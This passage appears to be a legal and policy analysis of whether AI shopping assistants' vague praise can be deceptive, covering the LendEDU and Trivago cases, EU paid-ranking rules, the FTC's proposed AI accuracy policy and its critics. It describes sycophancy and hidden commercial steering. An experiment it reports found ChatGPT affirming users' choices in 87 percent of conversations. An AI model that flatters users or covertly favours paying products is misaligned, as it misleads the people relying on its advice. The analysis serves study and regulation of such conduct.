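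The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, apply a related idea to advertising. They cover any promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. If the speaker has a connection to the seller that could affect how much weight people give the message, and the audience would not expect it, the connection must be disclosed clearly and conspicuously. The connection may be money, a free product, a family tie or a chance to win a prize. The duty applies even if most of the audience understands the connection, so long as a significant minority does not.

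The 2023 revision made two changes that matter for assistants. An endorser can now be something that only appears to be an individual, group or institution. The Guides therefore cover invented reviewers and virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that promote products on social media, and the wording could also fit an assistant with a name and a chatty manner. The revised Guides also say that online disclosures should be unavoidable.

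One of the FTC's new examples is a website that ranks wireless headphones and lets manufacturers pay for higher positions. The FTC considers such rankings deceptive whether or not the site claims to be objective. Disclosing the payments would not be enough, because they determine the order. A site that doesn't sell positions but earns a commission when readers follow its links only has to disclose the commission.

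The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of Section 5 and do not have the force of law, so the agency must still prove deception in each case.

The duty to disclose payment applies even to pure opinion, so Tushnet argues that the Guides "inherently, if covertly" recognise that puffery works. If consumers ignored remarks like "This hair color looks fabulous on me!", it would not matter to them whether the speaker was paid. The duty makes sense only if such remarks affect what people buy, and have less effect when people know about the payment.

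A defender of the puffery rule could reasonably answer that a paid endorser is in effect a seller whom the audience doesn't recognise as one, and that disclosure lets the audience discount the praise as it would any other seller's. This answer makes the FTC's two positions consistent, but it also makes the puffery defence depend on the audience knowing about the speaker's stake.

The Guides fit some assistants badly. They apply to advertising and other promotional messages, so they may not cover an answer that no seller paid for or arranged. If users take praise from a retailer's assistant as the retailer's own view, they are hearing from the advertiser and there is no separate endorser.

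### LendEDU's objective rankings

LendEDU was a website that compared student loans and other financial products. Delaware Business Now's *Feds sue Delaware-founded LendEDU over rating, endorsement practices* (2020) reports that the company credited its "strict editorial integrity" for ratings that were "completely objective and not influenced by compensation in any way". The Federal Trade Commission's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020) alleges that LendEDU in fact gave companies higher rankings, better star ratings and higher places in its tables in return for money, and that it added and removed companies on the same basis.

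*FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case Related to Deceptive Rankings* reproduces part of the FTC's complaint, which describes how LendEDU bargained with a lender over its ranking. The lender had fallen from first place to third. LendEDU's chief executive asked for $9.50 for each visitor who clicked through to the lender's site, and the lender got first place back for $8.50. LendEDU later asked for more. An executive wrote that the company wanted to keep the lender at number one, "but we need to justify the move from a business perspective", and the lender agreed to pay $15.

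LendEDU promised another lender by contract a ranking "[n]o lower than position 3" and moved it up from fourth. A lender that refused to pay more for second place dropped to fifth or lower.

In 2016, LendEDU added a line of fine print at the bottom of its site about possible compensation from advertisers. Around March 2019, after learning of the investigation, it listed the companies that might be paying it. The FTC said that LendEDU had put both notices where consumers were unlikely to see them.

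According to the complaint, LendEDU's employees, or their families, friends and associates, had also written or made up 111 of the company's 126 reviews on the review site Trustpilot, all with five stars. The reviewer "Scott", supposedly a high school student researching personal finance, was the administrator of LendEDU's retirement plan.

LendEDU and three of its executives settled in February 2020 without admitting or denying the allegations (Garrett, 2020, *Lender Ranking Website Accused By FTC Of Misleading Rankings*). They agreed to pay $350,000. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the final order forbids them to misrepresent how objective their rankings are or how much payment influences any content. It also requires them to disclose that influence, and most of its terms last 20 years.

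Emails and a contract could show that LendEDU had sold first place, so the FTC did not have to decide which lender was best. Proving in court that the top-ranked lender did not deserve its place might have been difficult. The case is therefore useful for judging praise that nobody can test directly. Its value as precedent is limited, however, because no judge tested the allegations and LendEDU had expressly promised objectivity. It doesn't establish what happens when a company merely lets people assume that its recommendations are neutral.

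### Trivago's green price

Trivago compares hotel prices from different booking sites. Its Australian television advertisements promised to make it easy to find "the ideal hotel for the best price". The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, sued over that promise and the site's design. Trivago fought the case, so Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia had to rule in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) on what the website implied.

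Booking sites paid Trivago a fee whenever a user clicked on one of their offers, and set the fee by bidding. If a bid fell below Trivago's minimum, users did not see the offer. For each hotel, an algorithm chose one of the remaining offers and displayed it in large green type with white space around it. Three others appeared beside it in smaller type, and the rest were behind a "More Deals" button.

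The two sides' computer experts agreed that in 66.8 percent of listings the green offer cost more than another offer for the same hotel, but they disagreed about how much the fee mattered. Professor Parkes considered the fee only the second most important factor, yet even his approach gave it a relative importance of 33.8 to 44.8 percent. In the ACCC's *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, its chair, Rod Sims, said Trivago had ranked offers "based primarily on" who would pay the most, but the judge needed only to find that the fee was a very significant factor.

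Moshinsky held that ordinary consumers would take "best" in "best price" to mean cheapest, because Trivago talked about different prices for the exact same room in its advertisements. Trivago admitted this part of the case. On its own, "best price" might have been puffery.

Trivago contested the claim about the green price, which is more interesting because Trivago used no words of praise. Moshinsky held that the colour, size and position of the offer implied that it was either the cheapest or had some other characteristic that made it more attractive than the rest. The second possibility is about as vague as "excellent choice", since it doesn't specify the characteristic. The judge could still test it, because the algorithm considered nothing about the offers themselves except their price. An economist gave evidence that, in theory, a high fee probably indicated an attractive offer, but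 Moshinsky gave that opinion very little weight.

Trivago also argued that it had corrected any false impression. From October 2017, users who hovered over an information button could read that the ranking took account of compensation from booking sites. The judge doubted that many would do so. He also found the text opaque, because it did not explicitly state that Trivago received the compensation or make clear how much it mattered.

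From December 2017, the "More Deals" button showed the lowest price available, so a careful user could see that the green offer was not the cheapest. Moshinsky thought many users would miss the small black figure, and others would notice it but conclude that the green offer must be better in some other way. Such a correction can leave the implied praise intact, because users who trust the ranking will assume there is a good reason for it.

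The ACCC also alleged that Trivago had led people to believe it offered an "impartial, objective and transparent" comparison. Moshinsky agreed, but only for the period up to 2 July 2018, when the television advertisements ended, because the ACCC had not proved that the impression continued without them. The green price, however, remained misleading until September 2019, the end of the period the case covered. The design of the page was enough to imply that one offer was better, but the finding about impartiality depended on how Trivago had advertised itself.

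Trivago lost an appeal in November 2020, and Moshinsky set the penalty in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). Over nearly three years, users had clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times, and 93 percent of those clicks were on the green offer. About 57 million were on a green offer that was not the cheapest. Trivago earned about A$53 million more from those 57 million clicks than it would have if users had clicked on the cheapest offers. Excluding cancelled bookings, users paid about A$30 million more for their rooms. Moshinsky inferred from the click data that the misleading conduct had caused nearly all of this extra cost. Nobody had run an experiment to see what users would choose on a page that was not misleading.

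Only about 3 percent of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held for the more expensive offers, each of those bookings cost a little over A$20 more than it had to, before accounting for cancellations. Few people would find out about so small a loss, let alone sue over it, which is one reason cases like this tend to need a regulator.

The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million. Trivago suggested no more than A$15 million, pointing out that at its profit margin the extra revenue had yielded only about A$1.7 million in profit. Moshinsky ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million and imposed a five-year injunction. He found that Trivago had designed the site and the algorithm intentionally, but he did not decide whether anyone there had meant to mislead, and he doubted that the evidence was enough to prove it. A suit for fraud could have failed for that reason, but the ACCC did not have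 to prove intent.

### The EU's ban on hidden paid ranking

In the EU, a regulator need not determine what a hidden payment led people to believe. A 2019 amendment added point 11a to Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Point 11a bans traders from providing search results in response to a consumer's online query without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or any payment made specifically to rank a product higher. National authorities have applied the ban since May 2022.

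The payment can be indirect, as when a hotel agrees to a larger commission on each booking in return for a higher ranking. An ordinary listing fee does not count. The Directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses. LendEDU's contracts would almost certainly fall under the ban.

Whether the ban covers an assistant depends on what the user asks. If a user types "Find me a hotel in Lisbon under €150" and the assistant lists five, this is effectively a search, and the assistant would have to disclose any payment for first place, whether or not it called that hotel "the best". But if the user has already found a hotel and asks whether it is any good, the reply "Excellent choice!" is hard to describe as a search result, even if the hotel has paid for the praise. A regulator would then have to rely on the Directive's general rules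 on misleading practices.

### From comparison sites to assistants

An assistant that recommends products for payment is much like LendEDU and Trivago. People use it to avoid comparing options themselves, and they cannot see how it chose. Moshinsky rejected the ACCC's term "advertisers" for the booking sites because he thought users would see Trivago as a price comparison service, not a page of advertisements. Someone who asks an assistant for advice could easily make the same assumption.

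A conversation may mislead people more effectively than Trivago's page did, because the page at least displayed three other prices next to the green one. An assistant often names a single product and fluently explains why it suits the user, who would have to ask again to learn about a cheaper one. Experiments on sponsored recommendations can test how much difference this makes.

The result in the Trivago case also depended on evidence that may not exist for a language model. The experts had the source code and could estimate how heavily the algorithm weighted the fee. A developer that writes "prefer our partners' products" into an assistant's instructions leaves similar evidence, but one that trains the preference into the model might leave no single line that states it. Investigators could still ask the assistant the same question many times, with and without the paying brand among the options,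 and compare the answers.

Much of the comparison fails when nobody has paid. If LendEDU had taken no money for its rankings, its promise would have been true and the FTC could not have brought its case about them. The headphone example in the Endorsement Guides and the EU's point 11a also require a payment. A user who believes that no seller is paying a general assistant may be right.

A retailer can have a stake in what its assistant recommends even if no outside party pays for the recommendation. It earns more from some products than from others, and it may instruct the assistant to recommend the more profitable ones. This is steering if the user expects the recommendation to depend on what suits him. The retailer can reply that everybody knows a shop wants to sell things, which is the argument behind section 542. That reply is weaker if the retailer has advertised the assistant as impartial.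 Its strength also depends on whether users see assistants as neutral, which surveys can measure.

When a general assistant receives no payment and has no goods to sell, its apparent neutrality means the company cannot easily claim that users knew to discount its praise. But apparent neutrality is not itself a violation, and a regulator or plaintiff must still show that something was false. Section 543 requires a dishonest opinion, and it is far from clear what would make a language model's opinion dishonest when its developer has no preference between two vacuum cleaners.

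In the ruling on Trivago's green price, Moshinsky held that displaying an offer as the best one implied that something about the offer made it better, and that this was false in many cases. Payment explained why the implied claim was false, but the claim was about the offer. By the same reasoning, if an assistant calls a vacuum cleaner "the best choice for you" merely because the user already seemed to like it, or because the brand name is common in its training data, the implied claim could be false even if no one paid. No court has yet extended the ruling this far, and the fee was central to the proof in Trivago's case.

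## Establish whether the assistant is presented and seen as neutral

If a company argues that users knew to discount its assistant's praise, an investigator has to find out what those users had been led to expect. The evidence can come from the company's statements about how the assistant answers and from users' beliefs. An investigator can collect the statements in an afternoon, but learning what users believe requires a survey, and a survey about trust in AI can easily miss whether they think the assistant is neutral.

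### Promises about advertising

In 2026, OpenAI said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic said the same year that its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertisements.

Both statements are factual claims under the tests in the puffery cases. Investigators could test OpenAI's by questioning its assistant repeatedly. OpenAI needs a reasonable basis for its claim, which would be false if advertising affected the answers, even in a way that nobody at the company had planned.

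Promises to keep advertisements away from an assistant's answers are narrower than they may sound. The company could still earn a commission on each sale or favour a retailer it had a partnership with. LendEDU, the loan comparison site, made a broader promise when it said that compensation did not influence its ratings "in any way". A user who hears that an assistant carries no advertisements may well conclude that nobody with a financial interest influences its recommendations. If that implied claim were false, the company could be liable for it.

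Each promise also covers only one product. Developers license their models to other businesses, and a retailer can build a shopping assistant on a licensed model and write the assistant's instructions. The developer's promise about its own app does not apply to the retailer's assistant, though a shopper who recognises the model's name may not realise this.

A company can change its policy, so the relevant promise is the one users had heard when the assistant praised the product. The finding that Trivago had posed as impartial, for instance, covered only the period when its television advertisements ran. An investigator should therefore keep a dated copy of the promise's exact wording.

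The FTC can hold companies to such commitments. Zweifel-Keegan made that point in *A view from DC* in October 2026, about safety commitments that leading AI developers had just made at the White House. A promise about advertising should be easier to enforce, because the company makes it directly to its users.

### The promise the FTC reads into marketing

Much of what companies say about their assistants is vaguer than this. In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, released on 1 July 2026, the FTC nevertheless proposed to treat it as a kind of promise.

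The FTC's argument begins with advertising copy from OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its assistant Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC concludes from such copy that AI companies have told the public, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".

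The FTC also thinks consumers expect accuracy partly because companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems and providing information, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026). This resembles the reasoning about Trivago's green price, where the page's design implied something its text did not state.

If consumers reasonably expect an honest attempt at the best answer, a company that secretly designs its system to do something else is likely to deceive them. The FTC calls this steering. In its leading political example, a developer trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts and doesn't tell users.

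A hidden preference for certain products fits the same theory, perhaps better. When a shopper asks which vacuum cleaner to buy, the best output is presumably the one that suits the shopper, not the one that earns the retailer the most. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that the FTC lists profit as a possible motive for steering, along with shaping public opinion and complying with state law.

The FTC holds that motive makes no difference. A developer that quietly favours energy-efficient machines out of concern for the climate would be in the same position as one paid to recommend a brand, as long as users expect neither.

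Under this theory, the false claim is the company's account of what its assistant is designed to do. As with LendEDU, the FTC could bring the case without judging the merits of the product. It would have to prove that the company led people to expect advice aimed at their own needs but designed the assistant to do something else.

### Honest mistakes and mixed aims

The FTC distinguishes steering from hallucinations, which are false statements that language models produce because of their technical limits. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that a hallucination alone would not raise a concern under Section 5, but a company could still be liable for misleading people about how often hallucinations happen.

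Suppose an assistant recommends a poor vacuum cleaner because it has confused two models with similar names. The proposed statement would not treat this mistake as steering. The same recommendation could be steering if the developer had trained the assistant to prefer a partner's products. A user would see the same words in both cases, so the FTC would need the company's instructions, training records or internal messages to tell them apart.

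Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of merit, is hard to classify as either a developer's aim or a technical limit. A developer that wants helpful answers may train a model on users' ratings and end up with one that approves of whatever the user plans to buy. The developer did not choose that result, but its training produced it. The outcome could depend on what the developer knew and whether it kept the training method after noticing the effect.

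According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC also accepts in its proposal that a system may legitimately balance brevity, clarity, relevance and accuracy, and that users sometimes ask for inaccurate output, as in fiction. A company could try to defend an assistant's warmth in the same way. Users plausibly expect an assistant to be friendly, but it is much less plausible that they expect friendliness to determine which product it calls excellent.

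### The disclosure the FTC wants

A company may pursue an unexpected aim if it discloses that aim clearly enough. Arnold & Porter says a notice may not be enough if it appears in the terms of service, or if users see it once and later marketing contradicts it. The overall impression users are left with determines whether the disclosure is adequate. PPC Land adds that the further a system departs from what consumers expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

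For a shop's assistant, this might mean displaying a notice such as "We favour products that earn us more" wherever it makes a recommendation. Few retailers would want to display that, so the requirement may work mainly by discouraging them from telling the assistant to favour those products.

Arnold & Porter points out that the proposal leaves unclear how often a company must repeat a notice, how it should explain a model's technical behaviour without overwhelming people, and what happens when a customer modifies a developer's model. The last question matters for shopping because the developer that advertised the model as accurate and the retailer that told it what to sell are often different companies. Experiments can show whether notices of this kind change what shoppers believe.

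### An order from the White House

The FTC wrote the proposal because of an executive order, not because of shopping assistants. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Five months earlier, an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" had barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

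According to Tech Policy Press (2026), the FTC released the proposal almost four months after its 90-day deadline. By then Colorado had repealed and replaced its law, and some observers had assumed that the agency had dropped the idea. In the proposal, the FTC also attacks the new law. In its view, a developer that could be liable for discriminatory results might distort accurate answers to avoid such results, and Section 5 would override a state law that required a company to deceive its customers.

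The FTC's press release (2026) quotes its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. Both sitting commissioners approved the proposal.

Ferguson had earlier warned against stretching Section 5 to cover AI. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and in December 2025 the agency set aside its order against the company. Zweifel-Keegan describes him as repeatedly sceptical of applying consumer protection law to AI before anyone has demonstrated harm. The Rytr dispute concerned unfairness, a separate branch of Section 5, so the two positions don't strictly conflict. But the agency issued its proposal before anyone had demonstrated a case of steering.

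The politics affect how far readers can rely on the document. A future commission might abandon it along with the campaign against state AI laws, or keep the theory and apply it mostly to commercial steering. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date.

Even a final version of the policy statement would not bind anyone directly. The law firm BCLP (2026) says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and found it curious that the FTC had asked for comments on one. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case, as it does under the Endorsement Guides.

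### Are the taglines themselves puffery?

The most thorough objection from within deception law came from Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to early 2021. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) accepts much of the proposal, agreeing that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, that motive is irrelevant, that fine print cannot correct a misleading impression, and that hallucinations deserve separate treatment.

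The disagreement is about whether the companies made the promise. Sayyed thinks the FTC's own 1983 Statement would class many of the lines the FTC quotes as puffery. Sayyed considers "Meet your thinking partner", "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion" aspirational phrases that nobody could prove false. Treating them as guarantees that a system serves only the user's aims, Sayyed argues, "inverts the puffery doctrine".

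If a court agreed, an AI company could defend both its own claims about truth and expertise and its assistant's praise for a vacuum cleaner as puffery, or obvious boasting. Both defenses depend on users not taking the words seriously, so a survey showing that users do could defeat both.

Some of the three slogans claim more than others. "Thinking partner" makes no measurable claim. "Truth-seeking" describes an aim, which an internal instruction to recommend a sponsor's products regardless of merit would contradict. "Like an expert in your pocket" is clearly figurative, but it encourages people to treat the assistant as an expert, and the FTC generally treats experts' opinions as representations of fact. Sayyed's argument is stronger on the question of who pays, because none of the slogans addresses it and an expert can work for a shop.

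Sayyed also objects that the FTC combined different companies' advertisements into a single promise attributed to the whole industry. Under the 1983 Statement and later cases, the agency may infer an implied claim from an advertisement alone only if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as surveys or consumer testimony, that reasonable people understand the advertisement to make the claim. Sayyed would require the FTC to apply this standard separately to each company and each claim, and notes that the FTC concedes that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy".

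Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) also objects that the FTC identified no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Sayyed adds that the agency's main evidence of companies secretly training models to distort facts was one news report about an employee's remarks. Sayyed argues that the FTC, which demands a reasonable basis from advertisers, should have a comparable basis for its own policy.

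On this view, materiality needs evidence too. In its 1983 Statement, the FTC promises "special caution" with implied claims when it cannot presume materiality. Sayyed also cites the FTC's policy of looking closely before it acts over products that are cheap, bought often and easy to evaluate, because dishonest sellers of such products already lose business to competitors. That description fits the assistant fairly well, since many people use one every day and can switch to another, but it doesn't fit the vacuum cleaner, which a shopper may buy once in ten years and never compare with the alternatives.

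Sayyed would rewrite the proposal so that a hidden aim is actionable only if consumers demonstrably expect something else and the difference is material, whatever the aim may be. The FTC's examples are all of left-wing distortion, while a footnote exempts some refusals and limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. (Sayyed thinks this imbalance also exposes the policy to a free-speech challenge.)

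Sayyed's rewritten rule would still cover a hidden commercial preference. If surveys showed that users of a shopping assistant expected recommendations based on their needs, and the retailer had ranked products by margin, the retailer could lose under Sayyed's version as well as the FTC's. The two versions differ mainly on whether the agency must run the survey first. The agency would be wise to run one when it can afford to.

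### What "accurate" means for a recommendation

Many of the organisations that commented objected to the word "accuracy". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, argued that nobody can apply it to a language model as a whole. The same model answers factual questions, writes poems and gives marriage advice, so there is no single standard to measure it against.

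The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually has different allies, reached a similar conclusion. It wrote that the FTC had exaggerated some of the companies' promises and minimised others, and that officials would end up deciding subjectively what counts as "the best possible output". It compared the proposal to a warning the agency sent in February 2026, which suggested that the selection of stories in Apple News might deceive users.

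Other critics accept the word but dispute how the FTC uses it. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that more than a decade of research contradicts the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. If a model underrates certain applicants because of flaws in its data, correcting the bias would bring its output closer to the truth. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build these systems and treats a model as accurate until somebody interferes with it.

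Neutrality is hard to define for recommendations. When an assistant calls a vacuum cleaner "one of the best you can buy," there is no correct rating for a developer to depart from. The assistant must weigh price against suction and noise against battery life, and no neutral weighting exists. Even a model the developer hadn't adjusted would have preferences, picked up from the reviews and advertisements in its training data.

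Sayyed would limit the policy to things someone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was told to avoid. The FTC would not call advice true or false because of its quality or viewpoint, so the policy would not cover "excellent choice." It would still cover a promise that nobody had paid for the answer, and an assistant's claim that "I compared the leading models" when it had compared nothing.

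The criticism is weaker where a seller's interest is involved. It is possible to show that a company instructed its assistant to recommend the company's own brand first without defining the best vacuum cleaner. The relevant comparison is between the aim the company described and the aim it built in, and companies usually write both down. The criticism is much harder to answer when no one has paid for the praise, because there may be no built-in aim that differs from the described one.

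ACT, an industry group, proposed judging expectations by the product, its audience and its stated purpose, since the best response from a creative-writing tool differs from the best response from an assistant for children. That seems right, but it will not always help companies, because users will expect more neutrality from an app marketed as an independent shopping adviser than from a chat window under a shop's logo.

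### Trust, reliance and belief in neutrality

Investigators who ask what users believe tend to confuse trust, reliance and perceived neutrality. A person can trust a salesman who has given good advice for years, while knowing that he works on commission. Someone can also rely on a stranger's suggestion without trusting the stranger, because the shop is about to close. And a buyer may be sure that a neighbour has no stake in the sale but still ignore the neighbour's advice, because the neighbour knows nothing about vacuum cleaners.

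| | What it looks like | Where the law uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "It's honest, and it knows about vacuum cleaners." | The exceptions in section 542 of the Restatement for special knowledge and relationships of trust |
| Reliance | The user buys the machine without checking any reviews. | Justifiable reliance in fraud, and evidence of materiality |
| Belief in neutrality | "Nobody gains if I pick this one." | Section 543, and whether an undisclosed connection misleads |

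The FTC's main evidence about users, a figure that more than 90 percent of people do not fact-check what AI systems tell them, shows how easily the ideas are confused. The figure comes from Anthropic's research, as reported in a Forbes column. Anthropic sells an assistant, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how rarely people check what assistants tell them.

Sayyed replies that the figure may establish reliance but is no evidence of what people think the system was trained to do. People may accept answers unchecked while assuming that the developer balanced accuracy against safety, legality and tone. Even reliance is uncertain, because people may leave an answer unchecked when they have already decided to ignore it.

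Evidence that users distrust an assistant can also mislead, because they may doubt its competence without doubting its neutrality. Many users have heard that assistants make things up, and a notice under the chat window may remind them to check important answers. A user who takes that advice may still never have wondered whether a manufacturer paid for the recommendation. A warning about mistakes does not correct a false belief about money, so a company that relied on one to show that users knew to be careful would not have shown that they knew the recommendation might be paid for.

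### An experiment with AI and human advisers

The best recent comparison of AI and human advisers is *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Warwick, University College London, Bath and UCLA. The researchers recruited 600 people online and kept 572 after exclusions. They entered those who had a decision to make into a lottery for £97 and asked them how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won.

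Before the final decision, some participants discussed it in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and a control group had no adviser. The researchers truthfully told everyone whether their adviser was a person or a machine, and gave human and AI advisers similar instructions.

The AI adviser got much better ratings:

| Rating | AI adviser | Human adviser |
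|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Rational (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 |
| Sycophantic (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 |
| "This advisor tried to manipulate me" | 1.41 | 1.58 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one about manipulation. Hardly anyone suspected either adviser of that.

The trust score averages responses to four statements, which say that the adviser consistently gave its best answer, was honest, was competent, and "was loyal to me and had motives that were in my best interest". Only the last is about motives, and the published average mixes it with the others, so an adviser could score well mainly because it seemed to know a lot. The rationality score includes whether the adviser is "objective", but a person can be objective about the facts and still earn a commission.

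No seller appeared in the experiment, so participants had little reason to suspect that either adviser would profit from their decision. The results suggest that people see an AI adviser as honest and well-meaning when nothing prompts them to doubt it. They don't establish that people would think the same of an assistant on a shop's website, or would rate it above a knowledgeable salesman. The human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words on average, compared with ChatGPT's 525, and they less often gave facts about the charity or reasons for their suggestions. Participants may have trusted ChatGPT more partly because its advice seemed to show more effort.

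### Trust without any change in behaviour

The donations did not reflect the ratings. People who had talked to ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to a person and £30.40 for those with no adviser. None of the differences was statistically significant. Someone defending an AI company could cite this as evidence that users admire an assistant's advice but still do what they had planned.

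These results don't show that participants rejected ChatGPT's advice. The statistical evidence that the advice made no difference compared with no advice was weak, so an effect of a few pounds remains possible. ChatGPT also gave participants little advice to reject. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

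The model answered very differently when the researchers put the decision to it directly, outside a conversation, giving the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that it came to resemble the human advisers by accommodating the user's view. A participant who agreed that the adviser "consistently gave their best answer" had no way of knowing that it was accommodating them.

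A single question typed into an empty chat may not show an investigator what an assistant tells real customers. An assistant might rank a vacuum cleaner fourth when someone asks for a list, but call it an excellent choice when a shopper says she is about to buy it. Testing should therefore include conversations in which the user says they are about to buy a particular product.

Other experiments that Maier and colleagues cite differ on how much the source of advice matters. Babin and Chauhan found that people playing economic games preferred human advice, and that it made them more generous than AI advice did. In an earlier experiment, Leib and colleagues found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or a machine. These studies concern money and morals, where people may have firm views. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar vacuum cleaners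 has less of an opinion to begin with, and might follow advice more readily.

Participants who found their adviser more sycophantic also found it less manipulative, with correlations of about −0.4 for both ChatGPT and the human advisers. They may have liked some advisers more and rated them better on everything, so the correlation doesn't show that agreement made participants less suspicious. But if agreement does have that effect, an assistant's flattery could help create the impression of neutrality that gives its praise legal significance.

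### When the promise and the belief differ

People do not always believe what they are told about who they are dealing with. Maier and colleagues assured every participant that the study involved no deception, yet only 64 percent of those advised by a person believed they had been talking to one. Users may be just as sceptical of a company's claim that advertisers do not influence its answers.

Widespread scepticism would not necessarily protect the company, since a claim can be deceptive even if most people see through it. If seven users in ten suspected that an assistant favoured sponsors and three in ten thought it was neutral, those three could be enough to make the claim deceptive. Academic averages are of limited use here because a court would want to know how many people would say that nobody profits from the recommendation, which cannot be worked out from a mean trust score of 5.64.

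In the opposite case, a company has promised nothing, but its users still believe the assistant is neutral. The company can argue that it did not create that belief. The FTC could respond that the product did, by giving advice as an adviser would without disclosing the payment that would have changed how people understood the advice. Sayyed accepts that the agency may sometimes presume what consumers believe when a company has omitted something, but would require evidence in other cases.

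A general survey about ChatGPT would be poor evidence in a case against a shop. The beliefs that count are those of the shop's customers, who see its logo, its name for the assistant and whatever it says about how the assistant chooses what to recommend. A useful survey would show them the assistant as it appears on the site and ask who, if anyone, gains when they buy what it recommends. This question should come before any about trust, because people who have just called an adviser honest may be reluctant to say that somebody is paying it.

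## Measure what people take from vague praise

A company could argue that shoppers learn nothing from the phrase "one of the best vacuum cleaners you can buy." Researchers can test this by asking shoppers what they took from it, which survey experts call the takeaway. Researchers have asked such questions for more than forty years about praise from advertisers, landlords and company executives, so most of the evidence concerns speakers who obviously want to sell something.

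### Whether people believe a seller's praise

In 1980, Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll showed people five commercials containing puffery and asked what the commercials stated or implied, and whether it was true. *Puffery on the Market* (Osovsky, 2016) reports that an average of 80.5 percent of respondents took away the literal boasts, and 44.7 percent took away the claims those boasts implied. In a 1981 study, Rotfeld and Rotzoll found that people were as likely to believe puffery as factual claims.

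The 44.7 percent matters more to a lawyer, because an implied claim can be false even when the boast is too vague to test. But Osovsky's account mentions no control group, so some of these people may have agreed with any plausible statement about the product. The 1981 result is also ambiguous, because people may believe boasts as readily as facts, or they may doubt the facts in advertisements as much as the boasts.

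Experiments in which people try the product are harder to explain away. Bruce Vanden Bergh and Leonard Reid showed people an advertisement that either overstated or understated the quality of a pen, and then let them use it. After trying the pen, people who had seen the overstated version thought less of the advertisement and were less inclined to buy, so they could not have ignored the praise. The understated version had the opposite effect. However, Michael Kamins and Lawrence Marks found this reaction only when the exaggeration was extreme.

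How people respond to an empty claim also depends on whom they think it is for. Alison Jing Xu and Robert Wyer (2010) tested advertisements with impressive but uninformative details, such as a cleansing gel with "Sebopur Complex" and a beer brewed by the "European Pilsen Method". According to the University of Illinois' *Head-scratching ad claims can alienate consumers, study finds*, people who thought they knew less than the intended audience rated the products higher, because they assumed the details were useful but too technical for them to understand. People who considered themselves well informed suspected a trick and reacted badly. But when the advertisements appeared in publications for professionals, both groups generally responded well, because they assumed the claims meant something to experts.

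That last result is the most relevant to assistants because a setting that suggested expertise led even knowledgeable readers to give empty claims some credit. An assistant marketed as an expert could have the same effect. However, Xu and Wyer did not test a conversation, and readers of a trade magazine still know they are looking at an advertisement.

### What "green" tells people

The best evidence that a vague word can convey definite facts comes from the FTC's research for its Green Guides, which advise companies on environmental advertising. In the summer of 2009, the polling firm Harris Interactive surveyed 3,777 American adults online for the agency. The survey tested sixteen phrases, including "green" and "eco-friendly", on wrapping paper, a laundry basket and kitchen flooring (FTC, 2010). Each person answered questions about two randomly chosen combinations of phrase and product.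 The control phrase was "new and improved", which has nothing to do with the environment.

People first answered an open question about what, if anything, the phrase suggested or implied. They then answered closed questions about whether it suggested each of seven attributes. Harris Interactive's *FTC Green Marketing Survey* (2009) reports the answers to the open question, and the table compares them with the FTC's figures for the closed questions.

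| What "green" told people about the product | Volunteered it | Agreed when asked, net of control |
|---|---|---|
| Made from recycled materials | 35% | 61% |
| Recyclable | 6% | 59% |
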